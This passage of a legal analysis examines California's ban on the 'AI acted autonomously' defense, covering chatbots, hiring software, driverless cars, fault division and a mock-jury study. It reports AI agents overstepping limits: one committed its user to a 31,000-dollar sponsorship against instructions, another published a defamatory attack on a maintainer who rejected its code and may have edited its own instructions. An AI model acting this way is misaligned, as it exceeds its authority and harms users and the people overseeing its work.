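She would do better with negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim that Air Canada lost on. California law requires only that the speaker had no reasonable ground for believing the statement. The dealer could not answer this claim by saying that the chatbot made up the van's history on its own, and would have to defend how it set up and checked the chatbot.

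The same difficulty arises in the ChatGPT suits. Carrier alleges that OpenAI's practices violate a criminal statute against anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide, and Tech Justice Law's October suits make similar allegations. The plaintiffs must show that people at OpenAI acted deliberately, not just that GPT-4o produced encouraging words, and barring the autonomy defense does not prove this for them.

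California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a corporation is liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible. This helps explain why Lines and Carrier both name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant and allege that he personally overruled the safety team. Proof of what Altman knew would help the plaintiffs far more than section 1714.46 would.

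In a defamation case, a private individual can win by proving negligence, but a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An analysis in the California Legislature's records lists defamation among torts based on negligence, which is accurate only for suits by private individuals. It predicts that AB 316 would stop companies from blaming an AI for defamatory output.

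*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows how a developer can win without needing to claim that its AI system acted alone. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI before trial because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the output, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and there was no evidence that anyone at the company knew the statement was false.

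Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, of Yale Law School, proposed a way to close this gap in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intention, a business could escape it by giving a person's job to a program. They think of the program as an agent that acts for people and creates risks for others, and they want courts to judge it by objective standards.

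They describe two ways of doing this. A court could presume that the program intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it did. Or the court could ignore intention and apply a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability. In either case the people and companies behind the program would be responsible, and they could not lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

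Under the first method, a court would presume that the car dealer's chatbot intended the customer to believe what it told her about the van. The dealer would then be responsible for the statement much as it would be for a salesman's lie. Under the second, the court would ask whether the dealer had taken reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from inventing facts.

Ayres and Balkin apply the proposal to defamation and copyright. The actual malice rule in defamation law exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people who discuss public affairs, and Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such fear. They would compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product instead of a reckless journalist. For copyright, they would treat an AI company's practices as fair use if it had taken enough reasonable steps to reduce infringement.

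Ayres and Balkin's proposal goes much further than section 1714.46, because it would change what the plaintiff has to prove, while the California rule only removes a defense. Their argument on defamation is also open to challenge. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so a state legislature cannot repeal it, and fear of lawsuits might still lead a company to make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, which would harm readers even if it did not harm the program. The proposal is easier to accept for fraud, where no comparable constitutional rule protects a business that makes false statements to its customers.

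### Hiring software

Employment law makes the role of intent especially clear because only one of its two kinds of discrimination claim requires it. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately screens out a protected group, whatever the employer intended.

The leading case on AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

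Workday argued that the anti-discrimination statutes did not cover it because it supplied software and its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the traditional task of rejecting candidates to Workday. She wrote that a distinction between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

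Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, but she let the disparate impact claims go forward. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. She did not decide whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

Section 1714.46 does not apply to these claims because they arise under federal law. It could apply to a similar suit under California's employment discrimination statute. The California Supreme Court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023) that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under that statute, so an applicant might sue both the employer and the software company.

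The employer and the software company could not argue that the model had learned on its own to disfavor older applicants. That argument would hardly have helped them before 2026 either, because the applicant in a disparate impact case challenges the use of the tool and its effect on a group, so it makes no difference whether a person or the training data produced the bias. An employer can still try to justify the practice as necessary to the business. Under the state's 2025 regulations on automated decisions, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of such testing, is also relevant.

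A disparate treatment claim would depend on other evidence of the employer's intent. An employer that bought a biased tool in good faith can deny that it intended to discriminate. But jurors could infer intent if its managers learned that the tool rejected nearly everyone over 50 and kept using it for that reason.

### Automated driving

In lawsuits over automated driving, defendants can usually blame a person. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, requires someone at the wheel, and Tesla has generally argued that this person was at fault or that the system was not responsible for the crash.

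*Molander v. Tesla* (2023), tried in Riverside County, arose from the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway at about 65 miles an hour. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had malfunctioned. Tesla said Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect. Tesla made an ordinary denial of causation, a defense that subdivision (c) now expressly protects.

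Tesla lost a Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in August 2025. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone when the car ran through an intersection and killed a 22-year-old bystander. Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator. The jury found both the driver and Tesla responsible and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla could have made the same arguments about the driver if the case had been tried under section 1714.46.

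A driverless car is a better test of the ban. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, so no court ruled on its defenses.

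If the same accident happened now, Cruise could blame the first impact on the driver who fled. It could also argue that even the best-designed car would have hit a woman thrown in front of it. But it would have no human driver to blame for the second set of injuries. Without the autonomy defense, its lawyers would have to explain why its engineers had not prepared the software to recognize a person underneath the car. They could still argue that the engineers had been careful and that this sequence of events was unforeseeable, though a pedestrian trapped under a vehicle is a familiar kind of accident.

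California had already moved in this direction with its Vehicle Code, which since 2012 has defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. The definition does not settle who must pay for a crash, but it rules out treating an empty car as its own operator.

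## How fault is divided once the AI cannot be blamed

Subdivision (c)(2) still allows a defendant to present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A company like Cruise could therefore blame the driver who hit the pedestrian first and fled. The provision also covers other companies and the plaintiff herself, since she is a person other than the defendant.

Unlike a 2026 Colorado statute on AI and discrimination, the subdivision includes no method for dividing fault. TechNet had complained about this gap, but courts mostly needed no guidance because California's judges and voters had worked out the method between 1975 and 1997. The new question is whether jurors may assign a share of the fault to the AI system itself.

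### Who pays for which losses

In November 1968 Nga Li was turning left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street when a taxi hit her car. The trial judge found that the taxi had been going too fast and that Li had turned when it was dangerously close. Under the law of the time, her own carelessness barred her entire claim. On appeal, the California Supreme Court adopted "pure" comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), which lets a plaintiff recover part of her loss even if she was more to blame than the defendant. Someone who is 70% responsible for her own $100,000 loss can collect $30,000.

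Three years later, in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court kept joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the full loss from any one of several liable defendants. A defendant that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, unless their contract provides otherwise. If one defendant is bankrupt, the others cover its share. The court also extended comparative fault to strict product liability that year, in *Daly v. General Motors*.

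Voters then limited joint liability in 1986 through Proposition 51, which added section 1431.2 to the California Civil Code. The section applies to suits over personal injury, property damage and wrongful death. Defendants are still jointly liable for economic losses, which are verifiable monetary losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. For non-economic losses, such as pain and emotional distress, each defendant owes only the share that matches its percentage of fault.

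The California Supreme Court's *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992) shows how this works. Mark DaFonte was 15 and on his second day at a ranch when the moving belt of a grape harvester caught his arm. Workers generally cannot sue their employers in tort, so he sued the harvester's manufacturer, Up-Right. The jury put 15% of the fault on DaFonte, 45% on his employer and 40% on Up-Right. It set his economic losses at $355,000 and his non-economic losses at $300,000.

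The trial judge subtracted 15% of the whole loss for DaFonte's own fault. He then subtracted 45% of the non-economic loss, or $135,000, for the employer's fault, which left $421,750 for Up-Right to pay. An appeal court restored the $135,000, reasoning that the employer had never been jointly liable in the first place. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the percentages must take in everyone at fault, including people who are absent or immune from suit, and that the plaintiff bears the loss if they don't pay. (The justices left the treatment of his workers' compensation benefits for further proceedings.)

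This rule could reduce the compensation that people injured by AI receive. Suppose that a clinic uses a medical chatbot built on a free model that an anonymous programmer fine-tuned and posted online. If the clinic proves that the programmer was careless, the patient loses the programmer's share of her non-economic damages, because she cannot find the programmer to collect it. Judges may include any wrongdoer absent from the trial when fault is divided, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants*. *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* (2016), by the defense firm HPY Law, reports that some trial judges in asbestos cases have let jurors assign fault to broad categories such as "insulation manufacturers", although no appeal court had ruled on the practice at that time.

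### An error in the Assembly's analysis

Citing *Li*, the California Assembly's staff wrote that if the vehicle's manufacturer in the XYZ Corp. example was also at fault, the pedestrian's recovery would fall "in proportion to any fault assigned to other parties".

That misstates *Li*, under which only the plaintiff's own fault reduces her damages. The manufacturer's fault matters because of section 1431.2, which the staff did not mention, and it affects only the non-economic damages that XYZ owes.

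Suppose the pedestrian is blameless and has $600,000 in economic damages and $400,000 in non-economic damages, and jurors put 70% of the fault on XYZ and 30% on the manufacturer. On the staff's account, XYZ would owe 70% of the total, or $700,000. In fact, it would owe all of the economic damages and 70% of the non-economic damages, or $880,000. The manufacturer would owe the remaining $120,000 in non-economic damages, so the pedestrian would recover everything if both companies could pay. A lawyer who relied on the staff's account would undervalue the claim against XYZ by $180,000, though the error does not change what AB 316 means.

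### Defects within a single product

The pedestrian might do better still under strict product liability. Shawn Wimberly seriously injured his face and teeth when the fork of his mountain bike broke. The Taiwanese manufacturer, which had welded the fork badly, settled with him for $135,000. He went to trial against Derby Cycle, which had ordered and distributed the forks. Derby wanted jurors to divide the fault, hoping they would blame the manufacturer for the weld and Derby would then owe nothing for Wimberly's $300,000 in non-economic losses.

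In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), the California Court of Appeal refused to apply Proposition 51. It held that a company strictly liable for a defective product cannot reduce its share by blaming others in the product's chain of distribution, from the manufacturer to the shop. The court reasoned that plaintiffs would otherwise have to prove negligence to collect their non-economic damages, a burden that strict liability is meant to remove.

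The exception is narrow. In *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1998), the California Court of Appeal applied Proposition 51 to an asbestos case that rested on strict liability alone, because the plaintiff's exposure came from several products. A careless plaintiff still recovers less, in proportion to her own fault. Jurors can also compare a manufacturer's defect with the negligence of someone outside the chain of distribution, as they did in a 1978 case about a defective shopping cart that a supermarket had failed to maintain.

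For AI, much will depend on whether a model and the product built around it count as one product. If XYZ's software and the car are a single product, the pedestrian could collect all her non-economic damages from either company. XYZ could argue that the bad software and the missing override are separate defects in separate products. The same dispute could arise when one company builds a chatbot on another's model. A deployer that only uses the system, like the grocer with its delivery robot, is probably outside the chain of distribution, so its fault would reduce the non-economic damages the robot's developer owes.

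Defendants who commit intentional torts such as fraud cannot reduce their liability under section 1431.2 by pointing to other people's negligence, as the California Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020).

### Could jurors give the AI system a share?

The robotics company might concede that blaming its robot won't defeat the pedestrian's claim, but still ask jurors to assign 40% of the fault to the navigation system. It could argue that subdivision (b) bars only the claim that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and that a 40% share leaves the humans responsible for the rest. It could add that "entity" is a broad word that the statute does not define.

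The word has a narrower meaning in California courtrooms. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 104. Nonperson Party* (2003) gives corporations, partnerships, cities and counties as examples of entities. Under the Council's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability* (2009), the instruction for dividing fault in product cases, jurors assign a percentage to each "person", meaning "an individual or a business entity".

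*DaFonte* is the company's best precedent. The jury in that case assigned 45% of the fault to an employer that no one could sue, and the company could argue that an AI system also cannot be sued but is partly to blame.

The California Supreme Court's *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) is a strong answer to that argument. Harvey Richards worked in shipyards for most of his life and smoked at least a pack a day for over 40 years. When he sued asbestos manufacturers over his damaged lungs, the last remaining defendant, Owens-Illinois, wanted jurors to assign some of the fault to tobacco companies, which were then immune under section 1714.45.

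The court held that jurors could not do so. A negligent employer is still legally at fault even though its workers can't sue it. The tobacco immunity was different because the Legislature had decided that the companies bore no legal fault for the harm, so there was no fault to compare. HPY Law quotes a later appeal decision that makes the same distinction between a wrongdoer that is immune from paying and "an entity that is not a tortfeasor".

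An AI system falls on the same side of that line as the tobacco companies, because it owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot breach one. Its behavior is more like a storm that helps bring down a badly built wall. The storm is a cause of the damage, but jurors do not assign it a share of the fault and reduce the homeowner's damages by that share. The Judicial Council of California's instruction on multiple causes treats outside events the same way.

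A judge should therefore keep the AI system off the verdict form. Assigning it a share of the fault would also bring back part of the autonomy defense. A deployer may still blame the company that built the system, because that company is an entity. The grocer can tell jurors that the robotics company skipped its tests and should take 80% of the fault, but not that the robot made a bad decision of its own and should take 40%.

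### What a share for the AI would cost

Suppose the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot has $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 in non-economic losses. She sues the robotics company and the grocer for negligence, and both can pay. What she can collect is

E × (1 − v) + N × d

where E is her economic loss, N her non-economic loss, v her own share of the fault, and d the combined share of the defendants who can pay.

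Suppose jurors would like to assign 10% of the fault to her for reading her phone, 20% to the robotics company, 30% to the grocer and 40% to the robot. The table shows what she collects if they can assign the robot its share, and two possible results if they cannot.

| What happens to the robot's 40% | Her share | Companies' share | Economic damages | Non-economic damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
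| The robot keeps it | 10% | 50% | $540,000 | $200,000 | $740,000 |
| The companies take all of it | 10% | 90% | $540,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |
| She takes 15 points and the companies take 25 | 25% | 75% | $450,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

If the robot's share of the fault still counts, she loses $160,000, which is 40% of her non-economic damages. She can still recover all her economic damages, because the two companies owe them jointly, however small their own shares are.

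Each point of fault assigned to the robot costs her $4,000, because it reduces only her non-economic damages, while each point assigned to her costs $10,000, because it reduces her economic damages as well. Keeping the robot off the verdict form is therefore worth $160,000 to her if jurors move all 40 of its points to the companies, but only $10,000 if they move 15 of them to her. If they move more than 16 to her, she recovers less than she would have if the law had let jurors blame the robot.

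California has no rule that gives the companies the share of fault jurors would have assigned to the robot. Jurors who cannot blame the robot must divide 100 percent of the fault among the remaining parties. AB 316's value to an injured person therefore depends partly on how jurors divide it.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues designed a mock-jury study, published in November 2026, to find out. They registered their questions and predictions before collecting data, and recruited 199 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first taught participants a simplified version of negligence law, in which an act counted as legal fault only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm probably would not have happened without it, and the harm was a foreseeable result of that kind of act.

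Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, each over a $100,000 loss. In two of the four, the company behind the AI had not contributed to the harm.

| Scenario | What happened | Did the AI company contribute? | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan shared cloned recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them made with AI. A scammer used a recording to get money from her husband. | No | 15.6% |
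| Weight-loss plan | A man with kidney disease ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and also followed a friend's advice to fast. | No | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for strangers. | Yes | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbor's business records from their shared server. | Yes | 37.1% |

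The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants could blame the AI system. In the second, they had to divide all the fault among the victim, the company and the end user. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed the result.

Of the 190 participants whose answers to both scenarios passed a reading check, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one scenario. Some treated it as an independent actor. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI a smaller share in the manuscript case because "it is up to the deployer to teach it". Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to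 blame the AI in the scenarios.

### Why the estimates range from 27% to 73%

Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers, counting each person's response to each scenario as one answer. The researchers called it "leakage" when that blame later moved to the victim or the end user instead of the company. The two estimates are based on nearly the same answers, but they differ because they rest on different ideas of where the AI's blame should have gone, not because of sampling error.

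Three participants happened to give identical first answers about the leaked manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Once they could no longer blame the AI, they disagreed:

- One gave the AI's 15 points to the company, for a split of 10, 55 and 35.
- Another answered 12, 47 and 41, which spreads the 15 points in proportion to the shares that the other three already had.
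- The last answered 25, 30 and 45. The author's and editor's shares rose by 25 points between them, and the company's fell by 10.

The higher figure assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. By that measure, blame leaked in both the second and the third answer, and in 71 of the 97 overall. The lower figure assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion. California judges use this method when a wrongdoer cannot pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), for instance, shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By that measure only the third answer shows leakage, and the total falls to 26 of 95. (The calculation is impossible for two answers that gave the AI all the fault.)

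Neither measure fits California law exactly. If jurors have judged each person's carelessness correctly and then added some blame for the machine, removing its share should leave the other shares in the same proportion to each other, which supports the lower figure. But some participants seem to have blamed the AI for the company's failures, such as not making the system ask before it deleted files. That blame belongs to the company, which supports the higher figure.

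The choice of scenarios also inflates the higher figure. About 25 of the 97 answers concerned the fake kidnapping or the weight-loss plan, in which the company had done nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who moved the AI's blame to the victim or the end user in those cases, rather than to the company, were right on the facts.

The choice of measure would matter to the pedestrian with the broken hip. If jurors spread the robot's 40% in proportion, her own share would rise from 10% to about 17%, and she would collect about $833,000, which is $67,000 less than if the companies took the full 40%. By the lower measure, though, no blame would have leaked.

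The victim received some of the blame in 40 of 97 answers by the higher measure and in 13 of 95 by the lower one. These counts are more informative than either headline figure because points assigned to the victim cost her the most.

### How far the results apply to real juries

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken part in 100 to 1,000 earlier studies on Prolific, so they were better educated than a typical jury and more used to following written instructions. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 quit, and the researchers dropped nine others who appeared to have used AI to answer.

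The scenarios combined the developer and the deployer into one company, because the researchers expected such businesses to divide their shares of fault by contract. The results therefore cannot show whether jurors would assign a robot's share to the company that built it or to the grocer that used it. Under section 1431.2, that division matters to the plaintiff whenever one of the two is insolvent.

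The victims in the study had also all been somewhat careless. The man in the data-loss case, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups. The Judicial Council of California advises judges not to instruct jurors on a plaintiff's negligence without substantial evidence of it, so leakage would be much less of a risk for a pedestrian who was watching the road.

Participants' percentages were rough even when their reasoning was consistent. They usually gave more fault to people they said could and should have prevented the harm. But when they described two parties in identical terms, the shares they assigned were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. So a 15-point shift in a single verdict could easily be noise.

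### The proposal to restore joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators bring back full joint and several liability for harm caused by generative AI. It would apply when two or more parties each deployed or used such a system without reasonable care and unintentionally caused an injury that cannot be divided between them. The victim could then collect all the damages from the AI company, even if jurors put most of the fault on an end user with no money.

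In California, the proposal would change only non-economic damages, because defendants are already jointly liable for economic losses. Suppose 15 of the robot's 40 points went to an end user who had sent it out with bad instructions and had no money, and the other 25 went to the companies. The pedestrian would collect $840,000 under current law, and the proposal would add $60,000. It would not help her if the 15 points went to her instead. The researchers acknowledge this limit and count 23 answers in which blame shifted only to the victim.

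Similar exceptions exist elsewhere. Nevada and Oregon generally make each defendant pay only its own share, except in certain cases involving toxic or hazardous substances. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly liable.

The obvious objection is that a company could pay for harm that was mostly someone else's fault. If a deployer was 5% to blame for the pedestrian's losses and a penniless end user was 95% to blame, the deployer would owe $620,000 under current law and the full $1 million under the proposal. California voters rejected that result in 1986 when they passed Proposition 51, which declared in the Civil Code that defendants should pay "in closer proportion to their degree of fault". In the ballot argument, quoted by the plaintiffs' firm Alexander Law in *limiting the application of proposition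 51 in cases involving public policy*, supporters wrote that "nothing is more unfair" than paying for damage that is someone else's fault.

Nguyen and colleagues concede that the cost could fall heavily on small and medium-sized AI companies and slow them down. They believe stronger incentives to make systems safe and to insure against harm would justify that cost. They may be right, but their experiment did not test this.

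It did test a different worry, that jurors who knew about joint liability would invent a little fault for an innocent company so that the victim could collect from it. In the third phase, participants who learned this rule had given the company no fault in 58 answers, and they changed only two of them. Across all the rules tested, answers shifted in the victim's favor by about four percentage points, and participants whose new answers crossed a legal threshold rarely admitted why. One participant cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim under a rule that bars victims who are half at fault, but gave the same reasons as before.

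The test was weak, however, because the researchers did not tell participants who could afford to pay. Participants therefore had little reason to assign fault to the company because it could pay. Real jurors may well guess that an AI company is richer than the person who typed the prompt.

Restricting the exception to generative AI would also be awkward in California. A chatbot company would owe all of a victim's non-economic damages, while the maker of a delivery robot might owe only its share for an equally careless mistake, even though section 1714.46 treats both systems alike. And because voters enacted section 1431.2, the Legislature probably could not create the exception without their approval.

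## What the rule means when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Jurors can divide fault among the people involved in an accident only if they can identify something one of them did wrong. That can be difficult with an AI agent, because the user sets a goal, the developer builds a system that works out the steps itself, and neither may have chosen the step that caused the harm.

Yao contrasts two requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may later find that it has compared several airlines, entered payment details and bought a ticket that nobody approved.

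If the ticket is a costly mistake, the user's lawyer will argue that the request was harmless, and the developer's lawyer will argue that nobody could have predicted this purchase. Both will also want to argue that the agent made the decision. Section 1714.46 bars that defense for both, because it covers those who used the AI as well as those who developed it. It does not establish which of them should have prevented the purchase.

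### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, the agent texted people connected with the event and secured a place after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. Against Heyneman's instructions, it also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

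Nobody appears to have sued, but the organizers could have sued Heyneman for the 24,000 francs. He would have wanted to answer that he was asleep and never agreed to anything. If California law applied, section 1633.14 of the Civil Code would largely defeat that answer. The section is part of the state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, a person can make a contract by dealing with an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without anyone reviewing what it does. Two such programs can also make a contract with each other, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the terms.

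The official comment to the model law describes an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. It also says that AI might one day produce programs able to act autonomously, and it leaves courts free to adapt the definition.

Section 1633.14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" in this way. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the two sides agreed, so a bot's message is not always binding. Heyneman's best argument would be mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for about $12,000 less than the intended price. The California Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale because the mistake was honest and holding the dealer to that price would have been unconscionable. An agent's unauthorized promise of $31,000 looks similar, although a judge might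 decide that someone who lets a bot negotiate overnight accepts the risk of a bad bargain.

Section 1714.46 would probably not apply in such a case. It concerns AI that allegedly caused harm, while the organizers would be complaining that Heyneman had not paid. Even if a court applied the section, subdivision (c) preserves mistake as a separate defense.

Heyneman could also have sued Shortwave, the San Francisco company that built the agent, Tasklet. He would have argued that a careful company would have made the agent ask before committing its user to a large payment. Because Shortwave developed the AI, it could not have argued in its defense that Tasklet made the deal on its own.

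A company whose AI agent overspends a customer's money would hardly need to argue that the agent acted on its own, because California law rarely allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak emptied the surrounding neighborhood, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), it refused to let a borrower sue for negligence over a bank's handling of an existing loan contract. Strict product liability does not cover purely financial loss either. The law makes exceptions for fraud, negligent misrepresentation and some special relationships, but the customer will usually have to rely on a contract that the company wrote.

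If a court allowed the negligence claim, both sides could use public statements by the company's founder, Andrew Lee, as evidence. Lee told CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. The company could use that statement to argue that Heyneman was at fault, an argument section 1714.46 allows. Lee also called agents "fundamentally hard to trust", and told the New York Times that a user might let a bot draft emails freely but require it to check before sending one. Heyneman's lawyer would ask why Tasklet did not work that way by default. The published accounts do not include the prompt, which would show how much of the blame was Heyneman's.

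### The coding agent's attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 he rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word personal attack containing factual errors on its blog.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment", using the open-source software OpenClaw, and had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.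 After the complaints began, the operator told the agent only "you should act more professional", and the agent kept running for six more days.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes the agent's activity log. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the attack appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked day and night.

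Shambaugh could sue the operator for defamation. If the operator ordered the attack, it is an ordinary case of a person using a tool to defame someone. If not, the operator will want to argue that the agent acted alone, but section 1714.46 bars that defense because the operator used the AI. The operator could still argue that the post was opinion, that it was true, or that a reasonable person would not have expected a bug-fixing program to attack anyone. The last argument is weak for someone who told the agent to answer critics without asking first and never read what it published. The agent's personality file also included the line "Don't stand down". The operator did not know when that line had appeared, and the agent may have added it, since OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to edit it. But letting an agent rewrite its own instructions is also a human decision, and a jury could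 find it careless.

The operator also had notice of the attack and left it online, a failing unrelated to the agent's autonomy. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern's owners could be liable for leaving a defamatory message on a restroom wall after someone complained. The operator controls the blog and could remove the attack much more easily than the tavern's owners could clean a wall.

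Shambaugh's main difficulty would be finding the operator. A California plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and then ask a court to order an internet company to identify them. Under *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), the plaintiff must first present enough evidence to support the libel claim. Even with a court order, the plaintiff may not be able to find an operator who has a false name and no fixed address.

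Claims against the companies behind the software would be harder to prove. OpenClaw's developers made the AI, so they could not use its autonomy as a defense, but they could point to the operator's instructions and lack of supervision. The operator had also switched among models from several companies, so Shambaugh might be unable to prove whose model wrote the post. AB 316 still allows a defendant to contest causation on that ground.

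### Could a company say that its agent went on a frolic?

In a comment quoted on The Shamblog, the agent compared its operator to an employer but said the comparison puts too much blame on the operator. It said a boss can retrain or dismiss a bad employee, while an operator can do little with an agent except add a line to its instructions.

Employer liability depends very little on what the employer could have done to prevent the harm. Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for harm that employees negligently cause within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A delivery company is liable when its driver runs a red light, however often it told its drivers to stop. A driver who detours a few streets to buy coffee is still within the scope of work, but one who takes the van to another city to visit a friend is on what the old cases call a "frolic of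 his own", and the employer is not liable.

In California, an employee's act falls within the scope of work if it is closely related to the job or is a generally foreseeable risk of the business. Disobeying the employer does not by itself take an act outside that scope. In *Perez v. Van Groningen & Sons* (1986), a farm worker plowing an orchard took his nephew along on the tractor without authorization. The nephew fell and was seriously injured, and the California Supreme Court held the employer liable.

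In its May 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised but did not answer the question of whether owners of "rogue AI" would try to say that it had acted "ultra vires", or outside the scope of its duties.

In most lawsuits the argument would fail even without section 1714.46. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee whose negligence is attributed to the company. The injured person sues the company for its own carelessness or for a defective product, and neither claim depends on the scope of anyone's employment. Even with a human employee, a frolic does not excuse the employer's own negligence. A company that hires a driver with a long record of crashes may be liable for that decision even if the driver crashes after leaving the assigned route.

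The argument would be stronger if a plaintiff asked the court to treat the agent as an employee, to avoid proving that the company was careless. The plaintiff would then have to prove that the agent had acted within the scope of its work. The company could therefore argue that "our agent went on a frolic" simply denies this, and that section 1714.46 bars only defenses.

That reading is too narrow. Subdivision (b) also provides that the defendant "may not assert" that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and a frolic is an act that an employee takes independently of the employer. A judge should reject the argument, at least if the company argues only that the agent departed from its instructions on its own. But it would also be odd to let the plaintiff rely on the rule of employer liability without its limits. The simplest solution is for the judge not to treat software as an employee at all,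 which would leave the plaintiff to prove negligence or a defect.

The frolic argument would often fail on the facts too. An employee on a frolic is acting for their own purposes, whereas an agent that causes trouble has usually been pursuing its assigned goal in a bad way. Heyneman's agent agreed to the sponsorship to get him the speech he had asked for. The agent was like a driver who speeds to make a delivery on time, and employers pay for the accidents such drivers cause.

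Section 1714.46 does not prevent a company from blaming a person, so the company can still use the frolic doctrine when an employee acted outside the job. If an accountant secretly used the firm's AI agent to harass a neighbor, the firm could argue that the harassment was not part of the accountant's job.

### Break-ins during safety tests

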